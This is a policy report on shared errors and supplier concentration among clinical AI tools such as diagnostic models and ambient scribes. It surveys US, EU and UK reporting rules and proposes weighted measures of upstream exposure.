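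Some of this could be one model giving the same wrong answer in both languages. But two of the questions drew five wrong answers each, so at least three models failed on each. One asked for the smallest human chromosome. All five wrong answers were chromosome 22, as older textbooks say, although chromosome 21 is smaller. The other asked for a woman's risk of carrying Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, which had to be calculated. If wrong answers were random, five would match about once in 81 times. However, wrong options are rarely equally likely to be chosen, and Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory because it rests on so few errors.

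*CGBench* (2025) found a different pattern in a harder genetics task. All the models missed the same 74.6% of items, but their wrong answers tended to be very different. A user who compared the answers would have noticed the disagreement.

Open-ended diagnosis may also produce more varied errors than multiple choice. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five models 2,133 written cases and compared their diagnoses with those of physicians. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The five models combined usually did at least as well as the best single one, so they didn't share all their errors. However, when both were wrong, two models gave the same top diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

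Tests that sort errors by type are less informative about overlap, because two models can be prone to the same type of error and still fail on different patients. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the reasoning of 17 models and found anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first impression, in several of them. Error rates varied widely by model, from 1.7% to 26.7%.

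In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had the same overall failure rate, 7.6%, but different weaknesses. Gemini did better at recognising rare diseases, and R1 did better at avoiding anchoring. In each category the difference was two evaluations out of about 70, which could easily be chance.

### Whether clinicians and models miss the same cases

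Clinicians are the usual safeguard against a model's errors, so whether they make the same errors as the model matters as much as whether other models do. In Zöller and colleagues' study, when a model left the correct diagnosis out of its top five, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. Adding one physician's opinion improved every model's results, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician.

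*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misdiagnosed 4 of 40 cases, and that most senior and most intermediate physicians also got each of those four wrong. Most senior physicians missed 17 of the 40 cases, so if the errors were independent, the expected overlap with the model's errors would be about 1.7 cases. Four cases are very few, however, and the model correctly diagnosed 13 cases that most physicians in each group missed. After the physicians saw the model's answers, the number of cases that the model and both groups all diagnosed correctly rose from 16 to 27.

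Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that every hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a model. Clinicians would first diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without help, and the model would then diagnose the same cases. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 8%, the model alone on 6%, and both on 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in

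$$0.095\times0.075\approx0.71\%$$

of cases. The observed overlap is 2.1 times that. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

This is hard for a single hospital because, at these error rates, 1,000 cases would contain only about seven joint errors by chance, too few to measure a ratio precisely. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. An expert also has to establish the right diagnosis for every case, and the hospital would have to repeat the audit after any major change to the model.

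A low overlap may not last once clinicians and models work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which some models answered before the clinician and others after. In a sample of 58 cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. Having the model answer without seeing the clinician's diagnosis would avoid this problem. Clinicians can be swayed too, so they should record their own opinion before they see the model's.

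### Scribes on the same recordings

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same consultations. The scribes made some of the same kinds of error, but usually not in the same consultation. They sorted the errors into 11 broad types and found 330 combinations of a consultation and an error type in which at least one scribe failed. Two or more scribes failed in 45 of these (13.6%). The study had no estimate of how many such overlaps to expect by chance.

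Some errors were specific to one product. All 53 errors in which a diagnosis was missing from the note came from the same scribe, probably because of how it formats its notes. Other errors came from the conversation itself. In one visit, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

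Tests in Ontario suggest that some details are difficult for nearly every scribe. Officials played simulated conversations to 20 products before approving them, and the province's auditor general reported the results. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 17 of the 20 missed important details about patients' mental health, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content (C.D. Howe Institute (2026)). These figures don't show whether the 12 recorded the same wrong drug. They are also old for this market, because they apply to scribes in use up to the summer of 2025.

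The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on five recorded primary care visits (UW Medicine, 2026). Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and another had speakers wearing masks (NEJM Clinician). The scribes' notes scored lower than the clinicians' on every measure of quality (Fox and colleagues). Researchers can't tell from average scores whether the scribes made the same mistakes, but they could check by comparing the notes from each recording line by line.

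### Invented words in the transcript

Speech recognition is a likely source of shared errors because several AI scribes can use the same software, and every later step depends on the transcript. In 2023, researchers testing OpenAI's Whisper found that its transcripts sometimes included whole sentences that no one had said, especially when a speaker paused. Those tests didn't measure the error rate of the adapted or newer systems that scribes use today.

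Fox and colleagues' more recent tests show how hard it can be to trace such a fault. When a patient's name was inaudible, the scribes often made one up, and one note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another note, the same scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy drug, which could be a speech-recognition error. But one of the three products received written transcripts instead of audio and still invented some patients' names or sex, so those errors must have come from the step that writes the note.

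Which backup would help depends on which component caused the error. If the speech recognition invents a sentence, a second language model working from the same transcript will probably repeat it. A backup with different speech recognition has a better chance of avoiding the error. If the language model guesses a missing name, a scribe could mark the name as unknown instead, which would be safer whichever component was at fault.

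### One sepsis model at many hospitals

When many hospitals use the same product, they can all have the same flaw even if competing models are not similar. The best-documented precedent is Epic's sepsis prediction model, which identified only a third of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine. Only 12% of the hospitalisations in which it raised an alert involved sepsis (*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*), so clinicians had to consider about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

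The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a language model, but it reached hospitals the way many language model products now do. Each hospital received the same formula through its EHR, along with Epic's own, more favourable test results. A hospital could have found the weakness by comparing its results with Epic's, but comparing them with another Epic hospital's might have shown only that both had the same experience.

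Epic later reworked its sepsis model and in 2022 began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better and make errors less uniform across hospitals. It also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another, so each hospital needs to test its own version. A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to do this reliably.

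### What clinicians catch before signing

Clinicians have an advantage when they check a scribe's note because they were at the visit. A doctor who has just finished a telephone call should notice if the note describes a physical examination. Other errors are easier to miss. In one of Fox and colleagues' cases, the clinician told a patient to take up to two paracetamol tablets at a time, but the note recorded half that dose. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist warns that omissions are harder to spot than inventions because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

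The available figures don't establish how many errors clinicians catch in everyday use. In one pilot that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%, so they do find errors when asked to look. The pilot didn't measure what they overlooked. In a vendor's study of other notes, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%, while clinicians working unaided flagged 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged many trivial ones.

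Checking a note is much easier when possible errors are pointed out. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians possible errors, some of which their automated reviewers had confirmed and others rejected. One clinician judged 29 of 30 to be genuine, and the other judged all 16 genuine. The two clinicians may have been too ready to agree. A busy doctor signing a note also has no list of possible errors to work from.

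When clinicians check a diagnosis, they don't already know the right answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI training. If products at many hospitals gave the same wrong recommendation, some of the doctors meant to catch the error would repeat it.

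## What health regulators can already see

Clinicians check one note at a time, but finding a mistake or supplier that hospitals share requires records from many of them. Regulators already collect a lot of information about health technology, mostly to protect patients' privacy or to check that individual products are safe. To reveal a shared supplier, a record must name the upstream provider and reach someone who can compare it with other hospitals' records, and few existing records do both.

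### Privacy contracts and breach reports in the United States

HIPAA requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. The law calls such a company a business associate, and a scribe vendor is one. If the vendor sends recordings to a cloud company, the vendor needs a similar contract with that company, but the hospital doesn't. HIPAA also doesn't require the vendor to tell the hospital which cloud company it uses.

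Together, these contracts record most of the supply chain behind clinical AI. But nobody has to file them with HHS, which normally sees them only during an investigation or audit. Like sub-processor lists, they also leave out any model that a vendor downloads and runs itself.

Providers must report data breaches to HHS, within 60 days of discovery if a breach affects 500 or more people and once a year for smaller ones. The form has a field for the name of any business associate where the breach happened. If a break-in at one scribe vendor led 40 hospitals to file reports, HHS could find the vendor by matching names. It might not learn that the attackers had come in through the vendor's cloud supplier, because the form covers the hospital's own business associate. The public would find the pattern harder to spot, since the department's website usually shows only whether a breach involved a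 business associate.

Under this law, a breach means that patient data was improperly accessed, used or disclosed. When a fault in Azure OpenAI stopped Dragon Copilot from writing notes for most of a day in February 2026, hospitals had nothing to report under these rules unless the fault also exposed data. This also applies to a model that makes the same kind of mistake in notes at many hospitals.

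HHS proposed a stricter security rule in January 2025. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) links the proposal to a substantial rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people. Hospitals and vendors would have to map how patient data enters, leaves and moves through their systems, and update the map at least once a year. Vendors that switch to an emergency plan would have to tell their customers within 24 hours.

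That notice would be an improvement because it would cover some outages that expose no data. But it would go to the vendor's customers, not to HHS, and the map would stay with the organisation that drew it.

None of this is in force. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are estimates rather than deadlines. Hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime.

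### The end of federal AI model cards

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs the voluntary federal certification programme for health software. By January 2024, more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

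From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. This "model card" covered who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. In October 2026, ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which ends the requirement on 28 December.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the medical device regulator and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety.

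ONC abandoned many of its other planned cuts. It had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria (Covington, 2026), but the final rule drops 14, revises seven and keeps 39, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule also ends developers' duty under the programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools, including the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and clinical practice change.

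The cards were a poor way to find shared suppliers. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer and funding source among the required facts, but an EHR company that built a tool on a rented foundation model could presumably have named itself as the developer. The requirement applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, so it didn't cover an AI scribe that a hospital bought separately. Developers also gave the cards to their users, not to ONC, so nobody had a national collection to compare.

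The cards were more useful for identifying possible shared errors. A hospital could have used them to check whether two of its predictive tools were trained on the same data, or to compare a developer's test results with its own. That comparison looks especially valuable after the experience with Epic's first sepsis model.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they require all 31 facts at the outset and again with every model update. A large health system may well get them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. In either case, no regulator would routinely see the answers.

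The government learns more about AI vendors when it hires them. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether it will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public found out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. CMS could check the vendors' work and demand changes because it was the customer, but it has no such contract for the AI scribes that hospitals buy.

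### Why medical device review misses most scribes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI medical devices by the end of 2025, according to CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*. Most ambient scribes don't need FDA authorisation, because US law defines a device largely by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnosing or treating disease, and vendors present their scribes as record-keeping tools.

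The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including some software for administration and patient records. It also excluded some decision support software, on several conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. An AI scribe that begins to suggest diagnoses may therefore stay outside FDA review if it shows the basis for its suggestions. This exclusion doesn't cover tools that analyse medical images.

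Medical device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. If a new device can connect to the internet, its maker must usually also submit a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. These lists are the nearest thing the United States has to a federal record of shared components in medical software, but the FDA has none for most AI scribes. Even for devices, a model reached over the internet may not count as a component, and the FDA doesn't record which hospitals use each product.

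### Advice from industry bodies

The Health Sector Coordinating Council published its guide to third-party AI in April 2026 through a cybersecurity group with more than 480 members. The voluntary guide recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they check their own suppliers and request an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models, outside services and other components behind a product.

It suggests that contracts provide for an inventory of all third-party models and data providers, notice of any changes, and a right to reject particular subcontractors. A hospital with these terms could find out whether its main and backup scribes depend on the same cloud, and could object if a vendor planned a change that would put both on the same one.

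Some vendors' standard terms, including Nabla's, fall well short of this. The guide recommends at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor retires a product, and help moving to a replacement. It also notes that some vendors refuse to sign hospitals' HIPAA contracts, so a hospital may struggle to get even basic terms.

The guide warns that hospitals can acquire AI without buying it, for example when an EHR company switches on a new feature, and advises them to look for AI in the software they already have. But it does not cover AI that hospitals build themselves or tools that staff use only for personal productivity, so an inventory based on it could omit an AI scribe built in-house or a free chatbot.

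Hospitals are also supposed to rate each AI product by the harm its failure could cause, from low to critical. The scale covers only one organisation's patients, finances and operations, so an AI scribe would get the same rating whether ten hospitals used it or a thousand. This is a sensible way for a hospital to decide how carefully to check a product, but a regulator would also need to know how many hospitals use it.

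The council has separately worked on mapping the sector's critical functions and their suppliers, which became more urgent after the Change Healthcare attack. Mapping by function is the right approach because Change's market share revealed so little. But the council can't compel vendors to disclose their suppliers, so its map can include only what members know and choose to share.

Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share information about security threats, gave similar advice in July 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*, it urged hospitals to make vendors disclose their models, training data, software dependencies and subcontractors. Health-ISAC also recommended monitoring AI products for as long as they are in use, because a check before purchase can't detect a later change of model.

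In principle, either body could combine what its members learn and find suppliers that no single hospital would recognise as shared. One contract term in the council's guide could hinder this. It calls for confidentiality about test results and performance figures, which might stop a hospital that found a scribe inventing examinations from warning others. The guide also says contracts must leave everyone free to report safety events to regulators, but no US regulator is responsible for collecting such reports about most scribes.

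### European rules on networks and AI

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, gives regulators a wider view of outages than HIPAA does. It covers medium-sized and large healthcare providers, as well as cloud companies, data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A loss of service can count as an incident even if no data is stolen, and the final report must include the probable cause. A national authority could therefore notice if several hospitals traced an outage to the same supplier.

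An EHR failure that forces a hospital back to paper would probably count as "significant", but a morning without an AI scribe might not. The directive also has no separate category for foundation models, so it covers a model developer only if the service fits another category, such as cloud computing.

The EU's NIS2 directive also requires hospitals to manage the security risks of their direct suppliers. An AI scribe vendor is a direct supplier, but the company that provides its model usually isn't. The directive does allow EU countries to assess the risks of a critical supply chain jointly with the European Commission. They could use this to trace the suppliers behind clinical AI without waiting for a failure. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline, so hospitals' duties began at different times.

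Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on them. A scribe vendor can therefore learn about the model it rents, but the developer has no duty to send the same documents to hospitals or health regulators. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission of those models and report serious incidents to its AI Office. The AI Office may know that a model has failed without knowing which hospitals use it.

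Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes emergency triage systems and many AI medical devices. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for triage systems and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay matters more for decision support than for plain note-taking, which may not count as high-risk.

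### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The United Kingdom is closest to having a power aimed at critical suppliers in health care. Its network security regulations already cover NHS trusts. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the regulations to data centres and managed IT services, and let regulators designate critical suppliers to the organisations covered.

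The Bill isn't law yet. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, many of its reforms will need further regulations to take effect (Travers Smith, *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

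As introduced, the Bill allowed a regulator to designate a company that supplied a covered organisation directly, if a failure of the company's systems could significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. A blood-testing company such as Synnovis is an obvious candidate. A scribe vendor is a weaker candidate as long as clinicians can type their own notes, and the company that provides the vendor's model may not supply the NHS directly. A large cloud company would come under the regulations in its own right.

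Regulators also have to know that a supplier is critical before they can designate it. The Bill would change the rules on gathering and sharing information, which might help regulators ask hospitals and vendors the right questions. Without asking them, regulators would tend to designate the suppliers whose importance was already obvious.

Regulators could learn more under the reporting rules. Organisations would have to notify the relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and send both a fuller report within 72 hours. The rules would also cover serious security incidents that hadn't yet disrupted any service, such as a break-in at a cloud company that the attackers hadn't begun to exploit.

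Managed service providers, data centres and certain digital service providers would then have to identify the customers that an incident had probably harmed, and keep them informed. A cloud company would therefore have to work out much of what a health regulator wants to know, but it would send its notices to its own customers. If one of them was a scribe vendor, the hospitals it supplies would hear about the incident only if the vendor told them. A small vendor might have no duty to do so, because the existing regulations exempt small digital service providers.

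Ministers need this information too. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that amendments the government published in August 2026 would let a senior minister order organisations in several sectors, including health, to stop using a vendor on national security grounds. The government would have to name the organisation that received the order but not the vendor. An order to remove a widely used product could disrupt many hospitals at once, much as a supplier's withdrawal would, and a minister who didn't know how many hospitals depended on it could badly misjudge the effect. Secrecy would also make it harder for hospitals to warn one another or plan a replacement together.

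A later amendment deals with AI more directly. The government tabled it on 19 October to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will depend on consultation with industry and further regulations.

The NHS relies mostly on local checks for AI scribes. NHS England's guidance leaves each organisation to assess a product's clinical safety, data protection and security before using it. A hospital's data protection assessment may well name the vendor's cloud and model suppliers, but the assessment stays with the hospital unless someone asks for it.

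NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers that have self-certified that they meet national standards. It gives NHS buyers a starting point and regulators a list of companies to question. But it doesn't show how many hospitals use each product or whether two vendors rely on the same underlying model.

### Whether new duties would favour large vendors

Any attempt to fill these gaps would add to vendors' costs, which large vendors can afford more easily. If small vendors left the market, a rule meant to reduce the danger of concentration could increase it. ONC used a similar argument for HTI-5. *ONC's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability (2026)* predicts that lower barriers to entry will increase competition and give providers more choice.

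In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a health lawyer and the founder of a healthcare investment firm cite estimates that a digital health start-up should budget $75,000 to $250,000 for basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. They argue that hospitals increasingly prefer vendors with a good regulatory record. In a December 2025 survey, 84% of responding healthcare organisations had a committee overseeing AI.

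The costs are small for the leading scribe vendors. By Menlo's estimates, $250,000 would be about 0.14% of Abridge's 2025 revenue and 1% of Nabla's US revenue. For a start-up with sales of $1 million, it would be 25%. Suppose that such costs drove out small vendors with 5% of the market between them, and that the survivors gained customers in proportion to their size. The HHI would rise from about 2,300 to

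$$\frac{2{,}300}{0.95^2}\approx 2{,}550$$

That increase of about 250 points is more than twice the rise that can make a merger presumptively unlawful in a market this concentrated, so the objection deserves serious attention.

But the evidence that regulation causes concentration is weak. CPI cites the dominance of Epic and Oracle Health in the EHR market and the growing share of investment going to the largest companies. Hospital mergers, switching costs and the appeal of built-in AI could explain much of this concentration, and the article doesn't compare regulated markets with unregulated ones.

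AI scribes, which mostly don't go through device review, offer a rough comparison. Three vendors had about three quarters of US scribe revenue in 2025, so light regulation evidently didn't prevent concentration, though vendors still had to meet privacy rules and hospitals' security requirements. The EHR market supports the objection better, since it became even more concentrated under 15 years of federal certification. HTI-5 may eventually provide a better test, if new EHR companies enter the market now that certification is cheaper.

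A duty to run clinical trials or continuous monitoring can be very expensive for a small company, but a duty to list its models, cloud providers and other suppliers costs far less. Aduvera, a small vendor, already publishes much of that information.

Leaving the matter to contracts could even mean more work for small vendors than reporting to one regulator. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample questions for AI vendors take up about 15 pages. A vendor with 100 hospital customers might have to answer 100 versions of them, but it would write a report to a regulator only once and update it when something changed. *Beyond the Algorithm* raises the possibility that specialist firms will sell compliance services to small developers, but leaves open whether they will appear soon enough.

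More vendors wouldn't reduce correlated exposure if they all rented the same model, and a regulator that exempted all small vendors from disclosure couldn't tell whether they did. It could instead ask small vendors only to name their suppliers, and reserve more demanding duties for products with many users or a direct role in treatment.

### Who reports what to whom

Hospitals already know many of their vendors, and vendors know their own suppliers. The main gap is that most of this information never reaches a health regulator:

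| Rule or scheme | Who reports to whom | What they report | Does it name the upstream provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA contracts | Nobody routinely; HHS can request them | Terms for handling patient data | Usually only in the vendor's own contracts |
| HIPAA breach reports | Vendor to provider, provider to HHS | Data breaches | Names the hospital's vendor, but not necessarily the vendor's suppliers |
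| Proposed HIPAA security rule | Vendor to its customers | Switch to an emergency plan | Not necessarily |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | Certified software developer to users | 31 facts about a predictive tool | Names the tool's developer, but not necessarily the model or cloud |
| FDA device rules | Device maker to FDA | Serious harm and software components | Sometimes, but most scribes are exempt |
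| US industry guides (voluntary) | Vendor to hospital | Models, clouds and subcontractors | Yes, if the vendor agrees |
| NIS2 | Covered hospitals and suppliers to national authorities | Significant incidents | Possibly, when it caused the incident |
| EU AI Act | Model developer to product developers and, for the most powerful models, the Commission | Model documentation and serious incidents | Yes, but not the hospitals that use it |
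| UK Bill, not yet law | Covered organisations to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre | Significant incidents | Yes, if it is covered and reports its own incident |
| NHS scribe registry | Scribe supplier to NHS England | Its own declaration that it meets standards | Not necessarily |

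## How correlated exposure could be measured

Financial supervisors have worked on a similar problem for several years, because banks and insurers also rent much of their technology from a few companies. One of their most useful tools is a register of technology contracts. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies to keep such a register and share it with their supervisors.

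### How the EU finds critical suppliers

Each entry in a DORA register links a technology contract to the business function it supports. For important functions, the company also records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service relies on. A bank whose fraud detection software is built on a rented model may therefore have to name the model's developer and the cloud company as well as the software vendor.

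Three European authorities, responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers to look for critical suppliers. Under Article 31 of DORA, they must consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

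ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the first designations started from the registers. Suppliers that the authorities judged critical could object in writing before the final decision (Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The final list had 19 companies (HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*), including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg (National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

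Each company has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities (RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). The authorities can examine how the company manages risk, reports incidents and controls its subcontractors.

### The UK regime

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt the whole financial sector, after consulting the supplier and the financial regulators. Regulators then oversee the supplier directly. Parliament created this power in 2023, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026), but the first designations took effect only in July 2026. They covered Oracle's UK company and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

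The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its designated critical third parties in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

None of the nine is mainly a developer of foundation models. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, UK regulators could question a designated cloud company that resold the developer's models, but this regime would give them no direct oversight of the developer. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms.

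### What financial supervisors still can't see

Surveys of financial firms show roughly how much they rely on the same suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those firms named, and the top three model providers for 44%, up from 18% two years earlier. By 2026, the top three had 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned that the samples differed between years, so some of the change may not be real.

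Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an international survey, found that 76% of financial companies used OpenAI, 57% used Google and 35% used Anthropic. These figures add up to 168%, so many companies used more than one developer. Those companies may have had good backups, or they may have needed each developer for a different task.

Both surveys count relationships without measuring how much work depends on each one. A bank that uses one model to assess every loan and another to tidy up emails has two relationships, but losing the loan model would do far more damage.

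In the 2026 UK survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A register that users fill in will therefore partly repeat what vendors have told them.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members about how they monitor AI. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half of respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Few tried to judge which AI services were critical, and those that did tended to rely on firms' own ratings. The Board found little evidence that anyone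 was studying in depth how easily firms could replace a supplier.

Inconsistent definitions also caused problems, because some firms classify a model they have bought and modified as third-party, while others classify it as their own. The same problem would arise in a health register with Heidi's speech recognition, which Heidi fine-tuned from a model whose original developer it hasn't named.

The Board proposed indicators for several aspects of dependence on AI suppliers, and most of them have a plausible equivalent in health care:

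| Aspect | One of the Board's indicators | Possible equivalent for health |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications using pre-trained models | Share of AI-drafted notes that need a rented model |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services | List of products that draft orders or warn of danger |
| Concentration | Critical services supported by one provider or closely connected ones | Share of clinical activity that stops if one provider fails |
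| Substitutability | Cost of switching and time it takes | Days until a tested replacement is working |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important institutions relying on AI suppliers for critical operations | Number of trauma centres, or hospitals with no close neighbour, that rely on the supplier |

There are several indicators to choose from rather than a single measure, and the Board acknowledges that linking them to particular dangers is difficult. A health regulator could start with a health-sector version of the concentration indicator, because it covers both market shares and the supply chain.

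### From market share to upstream exposure

Let $s_v$ be vendor $v$'s share of some clinical activity, such as AI-drafted notes. Let $d_{vu}$ be the fraction of that vendor's activity that would stop if upstream provider $u$ failed. The share of all activity that rests on the provider is

$$E_u=\sum_v s_v\,d_{vu}$$

Suppose five scribe vendors each draft 20% of notes. The vendor HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000. Four of the vendors can't work without a model from provider A, and the fifth can't work without one from provider B. Provider A's exposure is then 80% and provider B's is 20%, so the upstream HHI is 80² + 20² = 6,800.

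With 1,000 hospitals and a 1% daily chance of failure, the number of hospitals that lose their scribe each day has a standard deviation of about 44 if failures start with the vendors and 82 if they start with the model providers.

The hard part is estimating $d_{vu}$, which can differ from the provider's share of the computing work. A scribe that needs an outside model to finish each note is 100% dependent on that model, even if the model does little of the computing. If a scribe sends half its notes to each of two models and can't reroute them, its dependence on each is 50%. If either model can immediately take over all the work, the scribe's dependence on each is close to zero for a failure that affects only one.

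Exposures can add up to more than 100%. If all five vendors also rent speech recognition from the same company, that company's exposure is 100%, on top of the 80% and 20% for the two model providers. The regulator should therefore calculate an HHI for each layer, and only where the exposures in that layer add up to 100%. For other layers, it can report the largest exposures.

The same calculation can be extended to the model providers' own suppliers. If provider A runs entirely in one cloud and the fifth vendor hosts its software there, exposure to that cloud is 100%, even though the fifth vendor uses a different model. The regulator has to trace each vendor's dependence separately, because otherwise a vendor that relies on the cloud in two ways could be counted twice.

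### Weighting by harm, fallback and time

An exposure of 80% could be less dangerous than one of 15%, depending on what the product does. One way to allow for this is to multiply the exposure by three weights:

$$W_u=E_u\times c\times(1-b)\times t$$

Here $c$ is a score for the harm caused when the activity stops, $b$ is the fraction of lost work that a tested fallback can cover, and $t$ is the number of days until customers have a replacement or the original service returns, whichever is sooner. If a provider supports several products, the regulator can add up the figures for each product.

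This example uses invented numbers for three upstream providers. One supplies a model for writing routine notes, another a model for drafting orders, and the third runs a service that warns of dangerous drug combinations. Each exposure is a share of patient visits, so exposures can be compared across products.

| Upstream provider | Exposure, % | Harm score | Work covered by tested fallback | Days to replace | Exposure × harm | After fallback | After time |
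|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writing model | 80 | 1 | 75% | 10 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| Order-drafting model | 30 | 4 | 90% | 30 | 120 | 12 | 360 |
| Drug warning service | 15 | 10 | 0% | 20 | 150 | 150 | 3,000 |

The note-writing model ranks first by exposure alone, and the drug warning service ranks last. Including the harm scores reverses this ranking. The fallback weight then moves the order-drafting model to last place, because clinicians can enter most orders by hand. Adding the month it would take to replace the order-drafting model moves it back above the note-writing model.

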